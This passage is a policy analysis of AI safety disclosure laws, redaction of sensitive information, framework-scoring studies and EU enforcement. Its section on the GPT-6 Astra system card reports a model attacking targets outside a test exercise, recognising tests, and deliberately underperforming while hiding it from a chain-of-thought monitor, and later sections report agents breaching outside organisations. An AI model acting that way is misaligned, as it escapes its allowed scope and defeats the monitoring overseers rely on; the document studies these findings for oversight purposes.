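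A bad safety score is harder to classify. The company would lose sales if customers knew about it, but a competitor could not use it to build a better model, so a trade secret claim looks weak in California. It might be stronger in the EU, because the directive's recitals treat likely harm to a company's financial interests as a sign of commercial value. Signatories of the Code may not need to meet the trade secret definition, because "sensitive commercial information" is a broader term in ordinary language and could include a launch date or the price of a contract.

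Some information fits two of the three kinds. For example, a prompt that gets a model to explain a dangerous technique exposes a weakness in the safeguards and may also reveal the technique. The benchmark threshold in the earlier biological example fits none of them. The company treats a model as dangerous once it scores 50% on a laboratory benchmark. That figure would not help an attacker or show a competitor how to train a model, so the company would struggle to justify removing it.

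Some reasons for secrecy also last longer than others. A filter setting is sensitive only until the company replaces the filter, and a training method only until competitors discover it, but a laboratory technique can stay dangerous for decades. Neither the Code nor the state laws expressly require a company to restore a passage once the reason for removing it no longer applies. But California and New York allow only "necessary" redactions, so a company that publishes a new version of its framework should check whether the old redactions are still necessary.

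### One paragraph in three versions

The biological example can show how the rules apply to a text. This is an invented excerpt from the company's full Model Report. The two annexes stand in for the hazardous details.

> We gave 200 novices harmless laboratory tasks. Half used a version of the model without safeguards, which we had trained further on 40,000 laboratory protocols from Supplier A. In cell culture, 70 of 100 people succeeded with the model and 50 of 100 without it. Nine people completed the whole sequence with the model and six without it. The model helped most at the two steps in Annex B. Our filter blocks a conversation when its risk score passes 0.82. Attackers got past our safeguards in 5% of attempts, usually with the method in Annex C. We consider the remaining risk acceptable.

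California would accept a short summary, but suppose the company decides to publish the whole paragraph in its system card, with redactions:

> We gave 200 novices harmless laboratory tasks. Half used a version of the model without safeguards, which we had trained further on [1]. At cell culture, 70 of 100 succeeded with the model and 50 without it. Nine people completed the whole sequence with the model and six without it. The model helped most at [2]. Our filter blocks a conversation when [3]. Attackers got past our safeguards in 5% of attempts, usually with [4]. We consider the remaining risk acceptable. We removed [1] the source and amount of training data (trade secret), [2] the names of laboratory steps (public safety), [3] the filter setting (public safety) and [4] the method of attack (public safety and cybersecurity).

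The summary under the Code could be much shorter:

> In a study with novices, the model measurably helped with one laboratory task. The study was too small to show whether the model helps with the full sequence. We filter requests and responses and do not release the model's weights. With these safeguards, we consider the risk acceptable.

| Passage | Kind of secret | Reason to remove it in California | Reason to leave it out of the EU summary |
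|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier and amount of data | Commercial | A competitor could buy the same data | Same |
| Steps where the model helped most | Hazardous | Would tell an attacker where to use AI | Would partly defeat the model's refusals |
| Filter setting | Protective | Would help users stay just below it | Same |
| Method of attack | Protective and hazardous | Others could copy it | Same |
| Results of the study | None | None, so they stay | Detail beyond a "high-level" description |
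| Safeguards fail 5% of the time | None | None, so it stays | Detail beyond a "high-level" description |

The EU summary loses the most information in the last two rows. Neither of the Code's grounds for removal clearly covers the study's numbers or the 5% failure rate, but the company can still leave them out when it summarises. A reader of the EU summary then sees only the company's conclusion, while a reader of the Californian version could work out that the model made success at cell culture 1.4 times as likely, and could ask whether a 5% failure rate is low enough.

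Fear of encouraging attackers would be a poor reason for the company to redact the 5% figure as well. A determined attacker will try anyway, and the figure doesn't reveal how to succeed. The company's whole case for release also depends on it.

### Confidentiality agreements with evaluators and suppliers

Sometimes a company has a confidentiality agreement with someone else. The Code expects one with external evaluators, who must agree to protect commercially confidential information if they need access to it. Because evaluators also control the publication of their own findings, the company may need consent to publish an evaluator's report, and the evaluator may have to remove the company's secrets before publishing it.

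A confidentiality agreement can keep an evaluator's document out of the full Model Report, but the duty to report all relevant test results has no such exception. A company therefore can't use the agreement to hide an alarming score from the AI Office. Where the agreement stops the company from sharing details of the access and resources that evaluators had, the Code lets the evaluators send those details to the Office themselves.

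An evaluator's criticism is most likely to be missing from the public version. If outside testers complained that they had too little time, the company could leave this out of its EU summary. It has to be more careful in California, where the transparency report need only give the extent to which third parties took part, but the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that wrote "independent experts tested the model" but omitted that they had found a serious weakness could break this rule, which has no exception for promises of confidentiality.

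A company whose contract forbids it to name a supplier can leave the name out of the EU summary as sensitive commercial information. But SB 53's trade-secret exception covers only the company's own secrets, and its exception for complying with "federal or state law" doesn't cover a private contract. If the name is also the supplier's trade secret, the company could redact it because revealing it could violate trade-secret law. If the name is merely confidential, the company has no clear ground to redact it, though it can usually write a safety report without mentioning suppliers.

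Contracts can also limit what a company discloses in the full report. Confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, but the AI Act doesn't prescribe a Model Report, so a supplier could object that the company volunteered the information by signing the Code. Companies would be wise to explicitly allow reports to the AI Office in new contracts.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

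In the United States, companies can also argue that the Constitution protects them from having to publish such information. The main test of this argument so far concerns another California law, AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the company bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but, unlike SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets.

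Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, the state's law on disclosing generative AI training data. The suit, filed three days before the disclosure duty began, makes three constitutional claims. *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, published by Law360, quotes xAI calling the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

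xAI's first argument is that the law compels speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is closely tailored to it. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, so a more lenient test should apply. It told the appeals court that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends free speech against the government, supports California. In a brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information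 about commercial products.

xAI's second claim is that California is taking its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Publishing a secret destroys it, so an order to publish could amount to a taking. The third claim is that AB 2013 is too vague to tell a company how much it must disclose.

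In early March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continues. He accepted that xAI could sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but he found its property claim too abstract (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish consisted of trade secrets, but the judge said it had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). On speech, he thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a test between the strictest and the most lenient. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional (Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*), only that xAI had not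 met the demanding standard for emergency relief.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. Judge Bernal has paused his own proceedings in the meantime, and AB 2013 remains in force.

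The property claim looks weak on the present evidence. xAI has already posted a summary that lists broad groups such as public internet data, and no competitor could learn much from that. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is plausible for a dataset that nobody else has thought of using, but xAI would have to identify one. It could ask to do so under seal.

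### What the case means for safety reports

The appeal concerns only temporary relief from AB 2013, so a win for xAI would not strike down SB 53. The ruling also would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other federal circuits. But judges hearing a challenge to a safety law would probably consider its reasoning.

The safety laws are much less open to a trade-secret challenge than AB 2013 because they let companies redact trade secrets. A developer would struggle to claim that California has taken a secret that the law lets it redact. New York would need to keep this exception in any further publication rules its new office wrote.

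The safety laws may be more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge, because a company's account of catastrophic risk contains judgements about what might happen and how bad it would be, whereas the source of a dataset is a fact. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that the social media company X was likely to win its challenge to a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court objected that the law compelled platforms to express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make the same objection to having to say how dangerous its model is.

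California would have two good answers. SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and describe its own practices, so the state doesn't dictate an opinion. Preventing an incident that kills more than 50 people is also a weightier purpose than helping consumers compare chatbots. The state would have a serious case even under strict scrutiny, though it would have to explain why a confidential report to officials would not be enough.

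A court could also strike down part of SB 53 and leave the rest in force, because the California legislature made its provisions severable. The duty to publish facts, such as whether outside evaluators took part, might therefore remain even if a court rejected the duty to summarise a company's judgement of the risk. None of this would affect the EU's rules, since the First Amendment doesn't limit what the AI Office can require from an American company that offers its model in Europe.

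## How informative are the published documents?

Most published safety frameworks score badly when researchers grade them, mainly because companies are vague about how much risk they will accept and who can stop a release. Companies also revise these documents without listing every change. A good system card contains far more evidence than a framework, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

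### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

The most detailed study is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

The researchers scored the frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard, with five possible scores in between. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed all 780 scores. The team published its reasons for each score.

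| Group of criteria | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best of every framework combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere came last with 8%.

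SaferAI's standard is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, but this explains only part of the low scores. The last column of the table gives the score a company would get by copying the best existing framework on each criterion. A typical company could triple its overall score this way.

The companies did worst on finding risks that nobody has listed yet, where none scored above 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining the maximum risk they would accept, and often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, most described research they hoped to do but few existing safeguards. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve scored 0% for internal audit.

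The study has several limits. It measures whether a company describes a practice, so a company can score well for having a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high. Scorers can reasonably disagree about whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" addresses a criterion. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study scored Anthropic's voluntary policy of May 2025, not the compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for the new laws.

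Companies may also fail to do what they promise. SaferAI's researchers note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it promised in its framework to share test results. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber offence. The final version, published a month after the model, omitted them.

### An index of transparency and an index of safety

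*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), led by Stanford researchers, scores each company out of 100 based only on what it discloses about its main model, including the model's data, risks and effects on society. Seven of the thirteen companies submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

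The average score was 40, significantly lower than the year before (Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025)). FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* puts the earlier average at 58. Some of the fall may be because the researchers assessed a different set of companies. AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* reports that IBM scored 95, the index's highest score ever, and that only IBM gave outside researchers enough detail to recreate its training data process. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. They disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks, according to *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

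A high transparency score does not mean that a model is safe, because a company could describe its training data fully and never test whether the model helps people make weapons. The index also predates California's law and covers models that newer ones have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both disclosure and safety practice. In the July edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on public evidence up to 3 June and on a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The table gives the overall grades and those for the two areas closest to documentation.

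| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D- |

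The reviewers found that only Meta had improved, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

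These grades are a poor guide to how informative a company's documents are. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for safety frameworks even though neither has published a framework. The Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

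Different studies use different grading scales. Anthropic got 34% from SaferAI for its framework and a B- from the Institute's reviewers, who used SaferAI's indicators but scored more recent evidence themselves. Changes within one study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies.

### Why the test results are hard to compare

Even when two companies publish detailed results, the numbers may not mean the same thing. GovAI found this problem in biological tests, where methods, baselines and formats differ. It adds that the AI Office cannot easily see how companies monitor, escalate and respond to worrying biological findings, before or after release. Besides a standard format for reporting uplift, GovAI wants companies above all to:

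- test the versions of a model offered through trusted access programmes
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risks after release
- report how well safeguards hold up against attempts at biological misuse
- link each capability threshold to a named response.

A model's test score can vary with how the evaluator treats refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 55.8% on a virology test created by SecureBio, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. SecureBio ran what appears to be the same test on a pre-release version, left out the questions that Astra refused, and got 57.8%. If two companies each published only one figure and treated refusals differently, a reader could mistake the difference in method for a difference in how dangerous their models are.

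*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety frameworks also differ in how they define risk tiers, how often companies test, and how much margin they leave below a threshold. Some list deleting a model's weights as a possible response to danger, while others go no further than pausing development.

GovAI's standard format would solve only part of this problem, because two companies could report uplift in the same format but have tested people with different skills on different tasks.

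### What a reader can check in the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. The card is far more informative than any safety framework and includes many unfavorable findings about the model.

Readers can check some of the card. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can confirm the claimed 53% reduction from the counts. Researchers with access to Astra can repeat some of the public benchmarks, though the safeguards will interfere with the most dangerous ones. A dated change log lists later edits, including corrected scores on a health benchmark.

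The card also includes findings from named outside testers, which are sometimes less reassuring than OpenAI's own. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in difficult simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The testers could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was simulated had influenced its actions.

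Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days to test Astra, although 20 business days is appropriate for most tests under the Code. Apollo found little misbehaviour but warned that this was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model so often detected that it was being tested. None of these outside findings appear in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version that most people are more likely to read.

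Readers have to trust OpenAI for much of the rest. The 54,218 tasks are private, and OpenAI's own monitoring system decided what counted as misbehaviour. Astra scored 78% on an internal test of debugging research code, which OpenAI places below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but the text does not give the threshold. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a widely used browser and an operating system, but withheld the product names because the flaws might still be unpatched. The security company Irregular tested Astra separately and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI still rated Astra "Critical" for cyber offence, a more alarming conclusion than Irregular's result suggests.

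### Judgement calls that look like measurements

Several of the card's conclusions depend on choices that no experiment can settle.

| Choice | OpenAI's explanation | What another choice would change |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as correct answers in biology tests | Avoids underestimating the model | On a 60-question test, Astra's score would fall from 90% to 63%, below the 80% threshold |
| Set the threshold at 0.6 on a test of predicting how engineered viruses behave | Advice from internal and external experts | Astra scored 0.53, so a threshold of 0.5 would have put it over the line |
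| Release Astra although its reasoning is harder to monitor | The model's alignment is the main protection | A fixed minimum for monitoring might have delayed the release |

The first choice is sensible, because a model that refuses to answer may well know the answer, and a determined attacker might extract it. With the adjustment, Astra passed the threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests for the "High" biological level, rather than two.

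OpenAI describes its virus threshold as preliminary, but the card uses it and three similar thresholds to conclude that Astra does not need the safeguards for "Critical" biological risk. A reader who sees only "below threshold" could mistake a provisional decision for a finding about the model.

The decision about monitoring matters most. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's chain of thought caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this without being told to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The low scores elsewhere in the card are also weaker evidence that Astra lacks dangerous abilities, since it could have failed those tests on purpose. Astra was following instructions in this test, however,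 so the result doesn't show that it underperformed in the others.

OpenAI writes that it will not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that the model's alignment carries over to new situations. It does not say where the limit is, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it or whether OpenAI will keep the promise with its next model.

### A list of judgement calls that the regulator owns

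Martino Lena uses two of these choices, on refusals and on monitoring, to argue for her public taxonomy. She complains that the card doesn't mark either one as a value judgement, though she doesn't object to the decisions themselves. Her criticism is a little unfair about refusals, because OpenAI explains which error it wants to avoid. It is stronger about monitoring, because the card doesn't define the limit.

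Under her proposal, the AI Office would list the steps in a model's life where companies have to make such judgements, perhaps following the Code's own stages from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Each company would then record its decision at each step and the principle behind it. The Office could then see which companies make similar decisions and ask the outliers why they differ. Martino Lena suggests adding the list to the Code at its next revision. The Office could draft a first version from documents that are already public.

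In an entry on refusals, a company might be asked to state whether it counts them as right, counts them as wrong or leaves them out, and why. With that information and the number of refusals, the Office could convert every company's scores to the same basis.

The most likely problem is boilerplate, since a company could write "we balanced safety and usefulness" beside every entry and reveal nothing. The list would also miss choices that nobody had thought of, and companies might treat anything not on it as unimportant. It would work best for questions that every company faces and can answer precisely, such as where it sets a threshold and who approved it. Combined with GovAI's format for test results, the list would let officials compare both the results and the choices behind them.

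### Did California's law change the documents?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of safety frameworks from seven companies. It traces 710 commitments and checks whether each company's account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, described what had changed.

For 64% of the material changes, readers could not learn from the company's account which commitment had changed and in which direction. This strict measure includes cases where the company mentioned the subject only in general terms. The accounts gave no indication of 30% of the changes. Excluding newly added commitments, three-quarters of the changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

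Google DeepMind, for example, originally gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an illustration of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company dropped the figure from the new version but described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

Zhu used AI models for much of the coding, and no other person checked it independently. When two different models recoded a sample, they produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% in his own coding of that sample. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the general pattern held.

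The results do not suggest that SB 53 made revisions easier to follow. On the strict measure, 60% of material changes were unidentified in the three revisions before the law took effect, compared with 67% in the five after it. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions.

Companies now appear to promise more. By Zhu's counts, new commitments made up 26% of all material changes before 2026 and 43% afterwards. Almost half of the later commitments come from a single revision by Meta, and without it the figure would be 32%. The Future of Life Institute also found that companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds. Because the EU's rules were arriving at the same time, these changes cannot all be attributed to California's.

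California's SB 53 has not ensured that developers explain changes to their safety frameworks either. The law requires a justification for material modifications but does not define "material". Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's framework between December 2025 and June 2026 and found no published account of them.

Nobody seems to have similarly compared system cards from before and after the law. Such a comparison would have to account for changes in the models, since a more dangerous model would probably have a longer card regardless of the law.

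Anthropic's compliance framework has a detailed changelog, but readers cannot check it against the three earlier versions because Anthropic has withdrawn them. Zhu would require companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would also show readers what changed, and Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its voluntary policy.

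### Is the work missing or only unpublished?

A developer with a low score can reply that it does the safety work but keeps it private. SaferAI's researchers accept that this is possible, and the Future of Life Institute says it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The Astra card offers some support for the reply, because OpenAI describes the card's public section on safeguards as a summary of an internal report, which contains further details that could help attackers.

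The need for confidentiality explains some gaps in the published documents much better than others. A company has good reason to hide a working jailbreak, but an attacker gains nothing from learning that it has a risk officer or an internal audit team, and a competitor gains little. When a framework does not mention such basic arrangements, the company more likely lacks them or does not want to commit to them.

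Surveys can fill a few of these gaps, although they rely on what companies report about themselves. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies had answered the Institute's survey for the first time. xAI stopped answering it in 2026.

Someone with access to the full documents could often tell whether a detail was left out of the public version or never worked out. The AI Office can compare a signatory's unredacted framework with its public summary, and Illinois's auditors will be able to do something similar from 2028. The dates of internal records would be especially revealing. If OpenAI had already set a limit for monitoring when it released Astra, it should have a document from before 3 September with the figure, which it could show to the Office without publishing it. If it had to write one after the Office asked, it had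 not done the work before the release.

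## Who checks the documents, and what are the penalties?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand internal records from providers of general-purpose models and check the providers' documents against those records. In the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for checking the documents, and they can sue. From 2028, private auditors in Illinois will also check them.

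### From a request to a fine

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. It can ask for the documentation a provider has drawn up under the Act, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, what the provider must supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for its contents.

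The company in the biological example reported that attackers got past its safeguards in 5% of attempts. Suppose the rate in its logs was actually 12%. That is still within the company's own limit of one in six, so the decision to release the model might still be justified. But if the company repeated the 5% figure in reply to a request, the Commission could fine it for that answer alone.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself after consulting the AI Board. The Office can do this when the company's information is not enough to assess compliance, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. For a model without systemic risk, it therefore has to try to assess compliance from the company's information first. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, "including source code" (as reproduced in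 Blue Note Logic's *Article 92*), and must give reasons and a deadline.

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can demand risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, so a worrying Model Report is not enough by itself. A provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

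The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

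- breaks the Act's rules
- fails to answer a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- refuses access for an evaluation
- fails to carry out a corrective measure.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request or refusing access. It appears to confuse these fines with those for misleading national authorities, since Article 101 sets one ceiling for all four offences. The Commission must let the company respond before it imposes a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

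### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it got its powers. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reads them as a sign that the Office expects companies to have finished preparing, for instance by drafting their documentation and appointing a representative in the EU.

In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described what the Commission had asked some of the most advanced AI developers. It wanted to know how they protect their models, physically and against cyberattacks, from theft by people or by the AI itself. It also asked how much access external evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they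 monitor use after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the AI Office had already been in close contact with them.

A much larger group, more than 30 companies, had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. They included developers that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August, but the big companies whose summaries Blankvoort and colleagues could not find in January were obvious candidates. In October she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, as had several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

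If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission may send another and can fine the company if that also goes unanswered, according to Euractiv. Refusing a request can lead to a fine even if the company has broken no other rule (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A false answer is riskier than a late one, because the first request must warn of fines for incorrect information.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient.

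The later questions suggest what was missing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November report that the Commission had asked both companies for more details:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

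A company could not answer the first of these questions by voluntarily describing one breach, since it could describe a well-known incident in detail and omit others. The last question is also relevant to GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI found harder to monitor.

Mätzler and Euractiv date the first requests to August, but Bloomberg's sources date the requests about the breaches to October. Most likely, the August letters covered security in general and a later round dealt with the breaches.

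OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission's requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said of the replies only that the Commission is assessing them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. The Commission had not announced any proceedings when Stanciuc wrote on 6 December, and neither the requests nor the reported preparations are a finding that either company broke the law.

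The Commission could fine a company over the breaches only if the Act's exemption for research and testing didn't cover them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. The Commission would have a stronger case if a company had given misleading answers about a model already on the market, because it could then fine the company without first settling where testing ends.

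### Can the AI Office check what it receives?

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament. She added that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

The unit's forty people can read many documents, but repeating the tests behind them would take more staff time. If ten companies each released three models with systemic risk a year, testing every model for the four risks that every signatory must assess would require 120 evaluations. If each evaluation occupied two people for 20 business days, the total would be 4,800 working days, or about 22 people working full time for a year. That is more than half the unit, not counting anyone who reviews safety frameworks. The Office will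 have to choose a few models and hire outside testers for much of the work, as it has begun to do for biological threats.

Recruitment is difficult too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that staff must be EU citizens and that the office is under pressure to balance nationalities, which shrinks an already small pool of technical experts. The scientific panel can recruit more widely, and its members include Americans, Canadians and Britons. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, writes that the experts warned of inadequate security at leading developers and that many incidents may go unreported.

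In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including figures for computing and test results. The point about computing is a good one because a company calculates for itself whether it has passed 10^25 operations, and the Office has no independent way to measure this.

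The EU's experience with Anthropic's Mythos shows how hard it can be to get access to a model. On 10 September 2026, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5, which a limited number of approved partners had been using since June (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports a three-month delay, while BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, which evidently began before Mythos 5 came out. By comparison, ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within a week of its release.

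Anthropic was only partly responsible for the delay. In June, a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos and cut off ENISA's access, although some early testers, including Cisco, kept theirs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU could only request access until August, when it gained the power to demand it under Article 92. But a fine would be a poor remedy if US law forbade Anthropic to comply, and the company could argue that its non-compliance was neither intentional nor negligent.

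### Penalties in the states

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, even if they never publish a transparency report.

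New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, in addition to the daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement. These sums are small for the companies involved. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would have to commit 300 violations in California to face $300 million in penalties, or 3% of its revenue. The total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. If a company promised to test every model and skipped the test for eight of them, the attorney general would presumably claim eight violations.

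Companies may worry more about the rule against false statements than about the size of the penalty. In the biological example, a company that published the 5% failure rate, knowing from its own logs that the rate was 12%, could hardly call this a reasonable, good-faith mistake. A finding that it had misled the public about catastrophic risk would also help customers, investors and anyone else considering suing it.

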